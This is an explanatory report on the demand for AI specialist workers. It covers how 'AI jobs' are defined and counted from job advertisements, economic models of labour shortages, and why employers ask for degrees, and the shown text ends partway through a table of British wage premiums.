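# The Demand for Specialised AI Workers: Shortages, Credentials and Who Is Left Out

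## AI specialist jobs, labour shortages and why employers ask for degrees

AI specialists mainly design, train, adapt or deploy artificial intelligence systems. Common job titles include machine-learning engineer, data scientist, data engineer and AI research scientist. Employers say they cannot find enough of these specialists, and governments plan courses and immigration rules on that basis. The same employers usually ask for a university degree, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from a lack of capable people and how much from the way employers select candidates.

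The claim that there is a shortage of AI workers is hard to check because people use "AI worker" for several different kinds of worker and "shortage" for situations that call for different remedies.

### Four jobs in one product

Data engineers build pipelines, which are programs that collect, clean and store data automatically. For example, a bank may want software that catches payments made with stolen cards as they happen. Its payment records come from shops, cash machines and websites in different formats, and customers report fraud weeks later to a different department. A data engineer builds the pipelines that combine these data. In *Senior Data Engineer (Machine Learning (ML))* (2026), Britain's Government Recruitment Service advertised for someone who had built pipelines for AI uses and would work beside data scientists in a prototyping team.

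A data scientist then looks for what distinguishes fraudulent payments, tries several statistical models on past cases, and tells the fraud department how many honest customers a stricter setting would block. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data Scientists* lists both building and testing models and making recommendations to the business as part of the job. The British civil service's role description, *Data scientist* (Government Digital and Data Profession, 2025), adds that data scientists rely on data engineers to turn their work into a product.

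Machine-learning engineers turn a fraud model that works on a data scientist's laptop into a service that responds in a fraction of a second, all day, for millions of cards. They also maintain the service, because thieves change their habits and a model trained on last year's fraud gets worse. England's official training standard for the occupation, the Institute for Apprenticeships' *Machine learning engineer* (2024), covers building, deploying, monitoring and updating a model. Under the standard, data scientists give analytical guidance and data engineers prepare the data.

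The bank probably employs no AI research scientists. They work at universities or AI companies on the methods themselves, such as how a model can learn from very few examples, which matters here because very few payments are fraudulent. The closest category in American statistics is "computer and information research scientists". The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists a master's degree as the typical entry-level education for that occupation and a bachelor's degree for data scientists.

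In practice, data scientists in many firms also deploy models, and in small firms one person may do everything. The titles are also new. The British government added machine-learning engineer to its list of roles only in August 2024, after interviewing 27 staff who worked on AI and machine-learning services, according to CDDO's *How we’re continuously improving the Digital and Data Capability Framework* (2024). The same title can cover very different work. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) classed 94% of American advertisements for machine-learning engineers as jobs building AI, but only 52% of those for data scientists.

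### Builders, users and people whose tasks may change

People in the four jobs above build AI. The bank's fraud investigators use it when they open the system's alerts each morning and decide which customers to ring. Call-centre staff may do neither, but a chatbot could take over part of their work. In *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected limited demand for customer service representatives, procurement clerks and legal secretaries for similar reasons. The same person can use AI and also lose work to it. The fraud investigators, for example, may have fewer cases to investigate once the system improves.

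CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, warned in April 2026 that the usual counts of "AI workers" combine people who build AI, people who use it and people whose jobs it affects. Many researchers count job advertisements that list at least one AI-related skill. If the bank advertises for an investigator who is comfortable with AI tools, that advertisement counts. An older method counts everyone in certain occupations, whether or not they work with AI. CSET's earlier, occupation-based definition gives nearly 28 million AI workers in the United States, and its newer one gives about 519,000.

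The newer definition covers AI development jobs, which need specialised technical knowledge and contribute directly to building AI systems. CSET counts a project manager on a technical AI team but not a cloud database administrator, who maintains general infrastructure and needs no AI knowledge. In practice the rule is a little looser than its wording, because Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita told the experts who labelled their sample of job advertisements to include any job that clearly contributes to building AI, even if it needs no technical AI knowledge. The experts were to include a job that clearly needs such knowledge only if it at least might contribute to building AI. So even a narrow count of AI development jobs can include some people without advanced technical training.

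Confusing the groups leads to bad remedies. A bank with no machine-learning engineers needs people with years of preparation, while a bank whose investigators misread alerts may need to give them a short course. A call-centre worker whose job is shrinking may need a different one.

### What counts as a shortage

A labour shortage exists when employers want to hire more workers at the going wage than are willing and able to take the jobs. The definition specifies the going wage because almost any firm could use another engineer at half that wage, which would not make engineers scarce.

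American economists examined the idea of a labour shortage after the Second World War, when there was alarm about a shortage of engineers and scientists. At the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958) asked in *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers* whether there was a shortage and in what sense there could be one. A small example with invented numbers shows why the meaning of "shortage" matters.

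Suppose a city has 1,000 AI specialists, all working for $100,000 a year. Each extra $1,000 of pay brings in five more people, from other cities or related jobs, and makes employers want ten fewer. Then the city's firms all take up AI at once, and at every level of pay they want 300 more specialists than before. At $100,000 they now want 1,300 but can find only 1,000, a shortage of 300.

If pay rises to $120,000, employers want 1,100 people and 1,100 are available, so the shortage is over. Employers will still feel short of staff, because they have 200 fewer specialists than they wanted at the old salary and each one costs a fifth more. A manager who says "we can't find anyone" at this point means that good applicants cost too much. That may be a real problem for the firm, but it can hire if it is willing to pay $120,000.

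Pay seldom jumps like that, and training takes time. The English apprenticeship for machine-learning engineers typically lasts 24 months before the final assessment, so two years is a reasonable estimate of the delay. Suppose employers raise pay by $5,000 at each annual review, and 150 people see the vacancies, enrol on a two-year course and qualify.

| Year | Pay | Specialists wanted | Specialists available | Unfilled jobs |
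|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | 1,300 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 1 | $105,000 | 1,250 | 1,025 | 225 |
| 2 | $110,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 |

This shortage is real, but it ends without intervention. The number of new specialists could also exceed demand. If 300 people had enrolled, one for each vacancy they saw at the start, there would have been 150 more specialists than jobs in year 2.

The result is different when pay is fixed. A government department bound to a salary scale might keep offering $100,000 while the city's banks pay $120,000. Its posts would stay empty year after year, even though the market as a whole has no shortage. Training more people would help the department only once there were enough of them to bring the going wage back down to $100,000, which in this city takes 300. (The Government Recruitment Service's advertisement for a senior data engineer gave a single salary,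 £44,241, rather than a range.) If every employer in the city held pay at $100,000, the gap of 300 would persist, and pay would not attract anyone new into training.

### When demand keeps rising

Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, studied a harder case, in which demand rises again before the market has caught up with the last increase. Arrow set out the mathematics in a companion paper, *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands* (Arrow, 1958), in which employers raise pay in proportion to the number of jobs they cannot fill. Each raise would shrink the shortage if demand stayed constant. But demand is growing, so the wage needed to fill every job keeps rising and stays above the wage employers pay.

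With a single type of worker, Arrow's result comes down to one line. Starting from balance, the shortage grows until it reaches

shortage = e ÷ (k × (a + b))

where e is the number of extra workers that employers want each year, k is how much they raise pay per year for each unfilled job, and a and b are the responses of supply and demand to pay. In the city above, a is 5 and b is 10 for each $1,000. Let demand grow by 75 jobs a year, and let employers facing 300 vacancies raise pay by $5,000 a year. The shortage then settles at 300. Pay goes up every year, each rise closes 75 vacancies, and 75 new ones open.

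Under the formula, the gap would settle at 150 if employers reacted to vacancies twice as fast. If training were so slow that better pay brought in nobody, a would be zero and the gap would settle at 450. Arrow held the supply curve still for simplicity and noted that the argument holds as long as supply grows more slowly than demand. If the city's colleges turned out 30 extra specialists a year regardless of pay, the gap would be 180; if they turned out 75, it would close. This sort of shortage therefore lasts only when demand grows faster than training can add specialists and employers are slow to raise pay.

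Arrow also allowed for many connected markets, since an engineer can do some of a mathematician's work and more computing can replace some mathematicians. In his model, a shortage in one occupation also raises pay in related occupations, even where demand has not itself grown. A bank that cannot hire machine-learning engineers will try to hire software developers instead, which raises developers' pay.

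A forecast of fast job growth is not evidence for or against a shortage. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of American data scientists to grow by 34.6% between 2025 and 2035, and the number of computer and information research scientists by 21.8%. The bureau does not project an overall shortage or surplus, because its method assumes that the labour market will be in balance in 2035. The bureau also assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, and warns that its methods would probably not give reasonable results if technology advanced much faster.

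### Two accounts of a degree

In all these examples, a worker was either available or unavailable. Real employers have to decide who can do the job, and many start with a credential (a degree, certificate or licence that they can check).

Gary Becker's 1964 theory of human capital gives the obvious reason employers ask for degrees. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise it as the idea that education is an early investment that raises what people can produce later. A data scientist needs statistics, which universities teach, and the employer pays for that skill. But Becker also counted training on the job, as *Skills or Degree?* (Bone, Ehlinger and Stephany, 2024) points out in its review of the theory. If employers pay for skill, someone who learned the same statistics at work should be worth the same to them.

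*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) compares hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because the employer pays before finding out what the worker can do. Until then, the employer can judge applicants only by what it observes. Spence divides these observable characteristics into "signals", which applicants can change, such as education, and "indices", which are fixed, such as race and sex. A signal can tell applicants apart only if acquiring it takes less money, time or distress for the more capable ones. Otherwise, either everyone or no one would acquire it.

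His example has two groups of workers. Each worker in the first produces 1 unit of output for an employer, and each in the second produces 2. A unit of education costs the less productive worker 1 and the more productive worker half that, and it teaches neither of them anything useful. Suppose employers pay 2 to anybody with at least 1.2 units of education and 1 to everybody else. A less productive worker who studied would end up with 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, which is less than the 1 available without studying, so that worker doesn't study. A more productive worker does, and ends up with 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. Employers then find that their educated workers are more productive, so they keep the requirement. Their beliefs would be confirmed in the same way by any requirement between 1 and 2 units, so the level they settle on may be a historical accident.

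It can also be pure waste. If the two groups are equally large and nobody studies, employers cannot tell them apart and pay everyone the average, 1.5. With the bar at 1.2, both groups end up with less than that, because the less productive workers get 1 and the more productive ones get 1.4 after paying for their education.

Most computing degrees presumably both teach skills and signal ability, and the proportions are hard to measure because graduates would earn more in either case. The two explanations have different implications for people who learned some other way. If degrees matter for what they teach, a good short course can replace one as soon as the employer can see the skill. If they matter as signals, the course also has to be hard for weaker applicants to finish, so a certificate that anyone can get by clicking through slides won't be enough, however good the slides are.

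### Five hundred applicants

Signalling explains why an employer would take a degree into account. Employers who go further and reject every application without one do so largely to save time.

Suppose a bank advertises for machine-learning engineers and gets 500 applications. Its engineers can spare 60 hours for interviews, and each interview takes three hours of their time, so they can interview 20 applicants. Half of the applicants with a relevant degree could do the job, compared with a fifth of those without one.

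| Applicants | Number | Capable of the job |
|---|---|---|
| With the degree | 200 | 100 |
| Without it | 300 | 60 |
| All | 500 | 160 |

If the bank interviews 20 applicants chosen at random, it can expect six or seven of them to be capable, or ten if it first discards everyone without the degree. The filter excludes 60 of the 160 capable applicants, more than a third, but the bank is still better off. This would be true even if graduates were only slightly more likely to be capable than other applicants, because the filter costs the bank nothing and leaves more than enough graduates to fill the 20 interviews.

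A random draw would also have left more than 150 capable people without an interview, but the degree filter changes which capable people miss out. It raises a capable graduate's chance of an interview from 1 in 25 to 1 in 10 and cuts a capable non-graduate's chance from 1 in 25 to zero.

A skills test seems fairer than a degree filter, and it selects capable applicants more accurately. If a programming exercise passes 80% of capable applicants and 20% of the rest, 196 of the 500 applicants pass. Of those, 128 are capable, or about 65%, compared with 50% for the degree filter. They include 48 capable people without degrees. The bank now needs about 15 interviews to find ten capable people instead of 20, which saves roughly 14 hours. Spread over 500 applicants, that leaves less than two minutes each to set the exercise, mark it and check for cheating. A test marked by hand would therefore take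 more staff time than it saves in interviews. It is still worthwhile if marking is nearly automatic, or if the bank places a high value on the extra capable people it finds. Choosing applicants by what they can do, without requiring a particular degree, is called skills-based hiring, and the staff time it takes is one reason an employer might praise the idea but not adopt it.

The bank's figures might also be wrong. Perhaps two-fifths of the applicants without degrees could do the job, rather than one-fifth, but the bank wouldn't find out because its filter stops it from interviewing them. Spence noticed that when some kinds of applicant never show up in a market, employers' beliefs about them go uncorrected, and discrimination can persist simply because employers lack information.

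If every bank in the city filters the same way, the 60 capable applicants without degrees get no interviews, and the banks may still report that they cannot find people. They are considering only 100 of the 160 applicants who could do the work.

### Scarcity and degree requirements

The degree filter helps the bank because graduates are plentiful. Suppose only 40 people apply, ten of them graduates, and the share of capable people in each group stays the same. If the bank interviews only graduates, it finds five capable people and leaves ten of its 20 interview slots unused. Filling those slots with applicants who have no degree would find two more.

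So employers should relax degree requirements when workers are scarce and tighten them when workers are plentiful. Three economists tested the second half of this on the American recession that began in 2007. Modestino, Shoag and Ballance, in *Upskilling* (2015), took 13.5 million online advertisements from 2007, 2010 and 2012 for 74 middle-skill occupations, such as administrative assistant, security guard and construction manager. They compared states where unemployment rose a lot with states where it rose less. For each extra percentage point of unemployment, the share of advertisements asking for a bachelor's degree went up by about 0.5 points, and the share asking for at least two years' experience by about 0.8. (They counted degrees that an employer merely preferred; counting only firm requirements gave similar results.)

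Another possible explanation for the higher requirements is that the work itself became harder. In a 2013 survey that Modestino and colleagues cite, 58% of employers said the state of the labour market had let them hire graduates for work that school-leavers used to do, but 55% also said the skills in their jobs had evolved. To separate the two explanations, they used the return of American troops from Iraq and Afghanistan. Between 150,000 and 250,000 veterans a year rejoined the civilian labour force from 2009 to 2012, at times unrelated to local business conditions. Requirements rose for logisticians, an occupation with many veterans, but not for occupational therapy assistants, an occupation with few. The final version of the paper, published in 2020, reports that the pattern holds even within the same job title at the same firm, which is hard to explain if only the jobs changed.

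In another 2015 version, Modestino and colleagues estimated that the growing number of job seekers explained roughly 30% of the rise in requirements between 2007 and 2010, so most of the rise had other causes.

The first half of the prediction, about scarcity, matters more for AI. *Downskilling* (Modestino, Shoag and Ballance, 2016) tracked 82.5 million job advertisements through the recovery of 2010 to 2014. For each percentage point that local unemployment fell, the share of advertisements requiring a bachelor's degree fell by about 0.27 points. At that rate, even a five-point fall in unemployment would lower the share by less than 1.5 points. They found that the share also fell where the shale gas boom had drawn workers away, including in industries unrelated to gas.

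It is uncertain whether any of this applies to AI specialists. A security guard can do the job without a degree, so the employer loses little by dropping the requirement. But a machine-learning engineer needs mathematics that most people learn at university, and if Becker's account is the better one here, employers cannot waive the degree without losing the skill. The 2015 study also found no significant effect on requirements for graduate degrees, though these hardly varied in the middle-skill jobs it covered. Bone and colleagues nevertheless expected scarcity to loosen requirements in AI hiring, and they found fewer mentions of degrees for AI roles in British job advertisements.

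If AI specialists are scarce and employers use degrees mostly as a convenient filter, the share of AI development jobs that require a degree should fall when hiring gets harder and rise when it gets easier. If that share does not fall during a real shortage, either the degree provides something employers cannot get elsewhere, or they have not looked elsewhere.

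## What job advertisements show about the number and kind of AI jobs

Official labour statistics have no clear category for people who build AI, so most estimates of demand start from job advertisements. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor Market Effects of AI?* (Audoly, Guerin and Topa, 2026) reports that Lightcast, a company that sells labour-market data, collects advertisements from company career pages, job boards and sites that aggregate listings. Two research groups used Lightcast's data to count American advertisements for AI jobs in 2025, and one found about 331,000 while the other found about 995,000.

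### How CSET counted AI development jobs

The smaller figure comes from CSET. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita trained a program to pick out the AI development jobs among nearly 485 million American advertisements from January 2010 to February 2026. They began with 56,000 advertisements, combining a random sample of the whole collection with a random sample of those that mention AI or machine learning. They needed the second sample because only about three in every thousand advertisements are for AI development jobs. Experts then read 1,023 of the 56,000 and marked 230 as AI development jobs, judging mainly by title and duties because a list of skills does not separate people who build AI from people who use it.

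A program needs far more examples than that to learn from, and labelling 50,000 advertisements at two minutes each would take one person most of a working year. So Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita wrote more than 60 rules that label advertisements automatically, though imperfectly. Some rules look for particular words, so that an advertisement containing "build machine learning pipelines" is labelled an AI job and one with the title "attorney" is not. Other rules send a question to a language model, which can make finer distinctions. A business analyst who helps a data science team develop an AI product counts, but one who builds dashboards and needs only a conceptual grasp of machine learning does not.

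The rules sometimes conflict. If an AI company advertises for a lawyer and describes its business in the first paragraph, one rule may give a yes and another a no. Software called Snorkel Flow uses how often the rules agree and disagree to combine their answers into a single provisional label for each advertisement. The researchers used 50,000 of these labelled advertisements to train the final classifier, a logistic regression. This standard statistical method learns how much each feature of an advertisement should count towards a yes or a no.

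They tested the classifier on 108 other advertisements they had labelled by hand. It identified 43 of the 45 AI development jobs and wrongly labelled 7 of the other 63 advertisements as AI development jobs, so it classified 99 of the 108 correctly.

The classifier identified about 1.6 million AI development advertisements in the whole collection, or 0.3% of the total. In 2025 there were 331,445, about 0.8% of that year's advertisements and a fifth of all AI development advertisements since 2010. The number fell in 2023, when demand for technical staff dipped more generally, but AI development's share of all advertisements has risen again since 2024.

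The small test leaves some doubt about the total. If the classifier made errors at the same rates in the full collection as in the test, the true figure for 2025 would be about 298,000. But 42% of the test advertisements were for AI development jobs, compared with fewer than 1% of the collection, so the error rates could be quite different. American employers placed roughly 40 million advertisements in 2025. If the classifier wrongly accepted one in 500 of them, it would add 80,000 false AI jobs, a quarter of CSET's count. The test included only 63 advertisements for other jobs, too few to measure an error that rare.

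### From advertisements to workers

CSET used job advertisements to estimate that there were 519,000 AI development workers in March 2026, rather than classifying people one by one. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita assumed that if, say, 30% of the advertisements for an occupation are for AI development jobs, then 30% of the people in that occupation do AI development. They multiplied each occupation's share by the number of people in it, taken from Lightcast's collection of online worker profiles, and added up the results.

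They acknowledge that nobody has tested this assumption directly for AI jobs, though similar studies rely on it. It would fail if AI teams were growing faster than the teams around them. Suppose an occupation has 10,000 workers, of whom 1,000 build AI. In a year, employers place 300 advertisements for AI developers, equal to 30% of those they already have, because those teams are expanding. They place 900 for the other workers, equal to 10%. AI development then makes up a quarter of the advertisements, so the method estimates 2,500 AI developers when there are 1,000.

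The workforce estimate could also be too low. The occupation shares that Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita publish are averages over the years since 2010. If they used those averages to estimate the workforce, the early years, when AI work was rarer, would pull the estimate down.

The two CSET figures give a ratio of 64 advertisements in 2025 for every 100 people in AI development jobs. This ratio cannot show whether demand has outrun supply, because the number of workers is itself calculated from advertisements. If employers began advertising more AI development jobs within the same occupations, the estimated workforce would grow even if nobody had been hired.

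### Three times as many advertisements

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University's AI institute, gives the larger count because it covers all advertisements that ask for AI skills. Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* explains that Lightcast updates the list of qualifying skills every year and that the list includes AI ethics and governance. By this measure, 2.6% of American advertisements in 2025 were for AI jobs.

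The number behind that percentage can be worked out from the figures for the states. California had 170,881 AI-skill advertisements, which was 17.18% of the national total:

170,881 ÷ 0.1718 ≈ 995,000

Stanford HAI's count is three times CSET's for the same country and year, although both use data from the same supplier. Both counts imply a similar total of around 40 million advertisements for all jobs, so nearly all of the difference must come from how each defines an AI job. For example, the bank's advertisement for a fraud investigator is in Stanford HAI's count but should not be in CSET's.

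Another figure in the AI Index supports this explanation. Advertisements that list a machine-learning skill made up 0.99% of the American total, or about 385,000, which is close to CSET's count. The two sets of advertisements may not be the same, but most of the extra advertisements seem to drop out when the count includes only those that ask for something more technical than "AI".

The count depends on how an AI job is defined. In *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs*, Hatton and Lowney of Lightcast count only jobs in specifically AI occupations and find an even smaller share, 0.3% of advertisements in the first quarter of 2026. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, counts any advertisement that contains one of a long list of AI-related words, and put the share at 4.2% at the end of 2025. CSET's older, occupation-based method would have found 80 million advertisements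 since 2010.

| What counts as an AI job | Source | Share of advertisements | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI occupation | Hatton and Lowney | 0.3% | Early 2026 |
| AI development job | Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita | 0.8% | 2025 |
| At least one AI skill | Stanford HAI | 2.6% | 2025 |
| Any AI-related word | Indeed Hiring Lab | 4.2% | End of 2025 |
| Any job in a chosen occupation | CSET's older method | about 17% | 2010 to early 2026 |

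The older method gives a total of nearly 28 million workers, 54 times the new one's. CSET describes it as a measure of potential supply, meaning people who might do AI work, whether or not they do now. This measure is useful for deciding whom to retrain, but it makes claims about a shortage hard to interpret. If the country needed 10% more AI workers, that would mean 52,000 people under the new definition and 2.8 million under the old one.

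### Advertisements that mention AI for other reasons

Some advertisements mention AI even though the job has nothing to do with it. Indeed Hiring Lab examined the words around each mention of AI in several hundred thousand American advertisements from July 2024 to June 2025. In 52% of them, the employer wanted someone to build AI or use it directly. About 14% referred to AI tools that the employer used for recruitment. A quarter had no clear theme and often just contained a phrase such as "we are an AI-first company".

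In advertisements for food preparation and service jobs, 95% of the mentions of AI concerned recruitment. A restaurant that tells applicants it screens cooks with a chatbot therefore adds to Indeed's count, even if it isn't looking for AI skills. Among advertisements for driving jobs that mentioned AI, 47% described software that matches lorries to loads.

Indeed's share had reached 5.4% by the end of April 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *US Labor Market Trends* (2026). It had risen by more than a quarter in four months, but demand for AI specialists may have grown much less.

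The label "AI specialist jobs" can also mislead. The *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), by the accounting and consulting firm PwC, covers more than a billion advertisements from 27 countries and territories. It applies the label to every advertisement with at least one AI skill, such as prompt engineering (writing good instructions for an AI model). These advertisements rose by 68.9% between 2024 and 2025, while advertisements as a whole rose by 8.6%. Employers clearly want AI skills much more than they did, but if two-thirds of these advertisements are for people who don't build AI, as the American figures suggest, demand for specialists could have grown faster or slower than 68.9%.

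### Occupations and skills

Data scientists, data engineers, software developers and machine-learning engineers together account for nearly 45% of the AI development advertisements that CSET found. The rest are spread over many occupations, so counting only these four would miss more than half of the demand.

The titles also include jobs that do not qualify, such as nearly half of those advertised for data scientists. Even for two newer titles that sound more specialised, the classifier accepted only 74% of advertisements for natural language processing engineers, who work on software that handles human language, and 66% of those for general AI engineers. It rejected one advertisement for a "machine learning engineer" who would mainly have built mapping software using sensor data, and another for a generative AI engineer who would have taught clients about AI.

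Python was the most common specialised skill in AI-skill advertisements in 2025, with 258,674 mentions, nearly 30% more than in 2024. Although it is a standard programming language for building AI, about three-quarters of AI-skill advertisements did not mention it, another sign that most of them are not for people who build AI.

Mentions of skills for running AI systems on a large scale have grown faster than mentions of Python. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI-skill advertisements mentioning Python rose 391% compared with 2013–15, while those mentioning scalability rose 733% and those mentioning Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, rose 1,358%. This is consistent with more companies buying access to existing models instead of training their own, since somebody still has to connect the model to the company's data and keep it running. Mentions of retrieval-augmented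 generation, a way of supplying a model with relevant passages from a company's own documents before it answers, rose from 2,885 in 2024 to 12,609 in 2025.

Indeed Hiring Lab found that mentions of AI in job advertisements grew until early 2022, driven by machine learning and the kinds of modelling that data scientists had long done. Mentions then fell as hiring for those roles declined. They recovered from mid-2023 because employers had started asking for generative AI skills. A data scientist who lost a job in 2022 may not have been qualified for the jobs that appeared two years later, so vacancies can rise while capable people in the same field are looking for work.

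### Agents and engineers placed with customers

The newest demand is for people who work with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own instead of only answering questions. Employers placed more than 86,000 advertisements mentioning AI-agent skills in 2025, about 9% of all AI-skill advertisements. Hatton and Lowney found that most of the leading occupations were familiar technical ones, such as software developer and machine-learning engineer. Titles like "prompt engineer" are rare. The 1,000 biggest American firms by revenue placed about 30% of the advertisements mentioning AI-agent skills, compared with 12% of advertisements overall.

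Growth rates for new skills can look absurdly high because so few advertisements mentioned those skills before. The number of advertisements mentioning "agentic AI" rose by 10,854% between 2024 and 2025, from 151 to 16,541. In October 2026, Dynamic Business' *Show your work(flow)* reported the software company Employment Hero's finding that AI-related advertisements on its platform had risen by 608% in a year but still made up only 1.1% of new listings.

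The most recent broad figures come from Australia. In October 2026, advertisements on the job site SEEK that mentioned AI skills were up 72.6% on the year before, according to Dynamic Business' *What SEEK’s new jobs data reveals about which roles AI is taking*. Advertisements overall were down 6.4%. The share mentioning AI skills therefore rose by about 84%, with only a small part of that rise due to the falling total. SEEK's September figures also suggest a shift towards agents, as mentions of agentic AI had nearly tripled in a year while mentions of generative AI had grown by 31%.

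The job title "forward-deployed engineer" has grown especially fast in the United States. These software engineers are employed by a technology company but work inside a customer's organisation for the length of a project, fitting the product to the customer's data and systems. Rijo (2026), in *Forward-deployed engineer*, traces the role to the software company Palantir, whose early customers were intelligence and defence agencies. AI companies adopted the role in 2025 and 2026, when they found that customers were buying AI faster than those customers could put it to use. Amazon Web Services sends groups of five or six engineers to a customer for about 45 days.

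American advertisements for forward-deployed engineers, who work for a supplier on its customers' systems, were more than 1,000% higher in January to August 2026 than in the same months of 2025, while advertisements for technology jobs in general were 13% higher, according to Lightcast figures reported in *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026). Some of the growth is probably a change of name, since consultants already did similar work. Using a supplier's engineers also affects which employers advertise. A bank that might have hired three machine-learning engineers can instead have a supplier's team connect its fraud model to its payment records. The bank places no advertisement, and after six weeks the team moves on to another customer.

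### Sectors and places

Figures by sector are hard to interpret because they show who employs people with AI skills, and a bank may rely heavily on AI specialists employed by other companies. The information sector, which includes software publishing and telecommunications, leads the American figures in the AI Index. Advertisements asking for AI skills made up 13.2% of the sector's total in 2025, up from 7.8% a year earlier. The share was 6.5% in professional, scientific and technical services, 5.3% in finance and insurance, and 4.7% in manufacturing. It was lowest, at under 0.5%, in administrative support and waste management. PwC found much the same order worldwide, with 11.4% in technology, media and telecommunications and 0.9% in health care.

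California had the largest share of advertisements asking for AI skills, at 17.2%, followed by Texas with 8.1% and New York with 6.6%, about a third in total. California's share has fallen from over 25% in 2012 as demand has spread to other states. Washington, D.C., had the highest proportion of its own advertisements asking for an AI skill, at 6.2%, compared with 4.3% in California and 1.4% in Indiana. Jobs building AI may be more concentrated than these figures suggest, because employers everywhere can ask for staff who know how to use a chatbot.

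Even where demand is strongest, jobs requiring AI skills make up a small share of job advertisements. Singapore had the highest share of any country that Stanford HAI covers, at 4.7%. The share was 1.9% in Britain and 1.1% in Germany.

### What advertisements miss

A job advertisement shows that an employer was trying to hire, or wanted to appear to be. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for PATHWISE, CSET's map of AI and cybersecurity jobs, cautions that the data do not show whether anyone filled the advertised jobs. Figures on hiring are less dramatic. Stanford HAI, using LinkedIn data, reports that AI hiring in the United States grew about 9% faster than hiring overall in 2025. In Sweden it grew more slowly than hiring overall, even though 2.8% of Swedish advertisements asked for AI skills. LinkedIn and Lightcast define AI jobs differently, so the figures are not strictly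 comparable, but they show that a surge in advertisements need not mean an equal surge in hiring.

CSET points out that some advertisements are for "ghost jobs", which employers do not intend to fill, and that others come from a standard template or describe an ideal candidate whom the employer does not expect to find. A company may also list the same job on its own site and on several job boards. If the wording differs, a data supplier has to decide whether the advertisements are for the same vacancy. Suppliers often do not fully disclose their methods or error rates.

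Other jobs never appear in an advertisement. In July 2025 Google hired key staff from Windsurf, which makes an AI tool for programmers, as part of a $2.4 billion deal to license Windsurf's technology. Companies also promote their own engineers into management, which may be one reason why vice-presidents of engineering and data managers make up a large part of CSET's estimate of the workforce but are much less prominent in the advertisements it analysed. Another possible reason, according to Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, is that employers want a different mix of people from the one they have.

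Advertisement counts also don't distinguish jobs that are hard to fill from jobs that are merely numerous. Suppose one bank advertises for 100 AI specialists and hires them all within a month. A second bank wants only 25, finds nobody, and places the same 25 advertisements again every three months. Each bank places 100 advertisements that year, but only the second has trouble hiring. For Arrow's formula, advertisements give at best a rough idea of how many extra workers employers want each year, and no information about how quickly employers raise pay or how many people respond when they do.

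## What job advertisements ask for: degrees, skills and experience

Bone and colleagues studied about eleven million British job advertisements from January 2018 to June 2024 to see whether a shortage of workers was loosening degree requirements in AI hiring. They found a small fall in these requirements, but advertisements for jobs needing AI skills still asked for qualifications far more often than other advertisements did.

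### British advertisements, 2018 to 2024

The share of job advertisements asking for AI skills that stated an education requirement fell from 36% in 2018 to about 31% in 2023. The average for the whole period was about 33%, compared with 12% for other jobs.

Bone and colleagues counted every advertisement that mentioned at least one of 157 skills that Lightcast classes as AI or machine learning. These skills include PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, but also AI copywriting, Amazon Alexa and interactive kiosks. Like other counts of AI-skill advertisements, this one combines jobs that involve building AI with jobs that involve using it, and employers probably ask for degrees less often when they are hiring users.

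A change in that mix could explain the whole fall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of advertisements for people who build AI state an education requirement, compared with 20% of those for people who use it. If builders make up 80% of the advertisements, the overall share is 36%. If they later make up 55%, it falls to 31%, even though no employer has changed its requirements. Bone and colleagues found that advertisements listing more AI skills asked for education more often, so a growing number of advertisements that mention AI only in passing would lower the overall share.

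The word "requirement" is also loose, because an education requirement can sometimes be met without a degree. The researchers reproduce an advertisement for a machine-learning job in London that asks for either a professional qualification or a bachelor's degree in computing, mathematics or a related field.

### What a degree adds to advertised pay

Bone and colleagues also reasoned that employers who value skills above degrees should pay accordingly. About 39% of the advertisements gave a salary, and the researchers used these to estimate what each requirement adds to it:

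log(wage) = constant + b₁ × AI skill + b₂ × education + b₃ × years of experience + adjustments + error

"AI skill" is 1 if the advertisement asks for at least one AI skill and 0 otherwise. "Education" stands for several such 1-or-0 terms, one for each level of qualification, and each level is compared with advertisements that state no education requirement. The adjustments account for differences between years, regions, industries and nine broad occupational groups.

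The coefficient on an AI skill was 0.23. For education, it was 0.08 for a bachelor's degree, 0.13 for a master's and 0.33 for a PhD. Because the equation uses the logarithm of pay, these numbers are not quite percentages. The AI figure converts like this:

e^0.23 − 1 ≈ 0.26

A job that would otherwise pay £40,000 pays about £50,300 if its advertisement lists an AI skill, a premium of 26%. Converting the other coefficients to percentages in the same way gives premiums of 8% for a bachelor's degree, 14% for a master's and 39% for a PhD. Bone and colleagues read the coefficients directly as percentages, which makes little difference for small numbers but understates the larger ones. The estimates use 899,160 advertisements, about 8% of the collection, because an advertisement had to state both a salary and a number of years' experience to be included.

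On these figures an AI skill is worth more than a master's degree, but the year-by-year results do not show degrees losing value. Between 2022 and 2023 the coefficient on an AI skill fell from 0.26 to 0.18, while the coefficients on a bachelor's degree and a PhD rose from 0.07 to 0.10 and from 0.23 to 0.41, respectively.

Among advertisements that ask for AI skills, those that also ask for a degree offer almost no more pay than those that don't. The table shows the extra pay as a percentage, before and after adjusting for the experience employers want.

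| Degree asked for | Other jobs | AI-skill jobs | Other jobs, adjusted for experience | AI-skill jobs, adjusted for experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | +7% | −9% | +8% | −2% |
| Master's | +12% | +3% | +13% | +9% |
| PhD | +34% | 0% | +42% | +12% |

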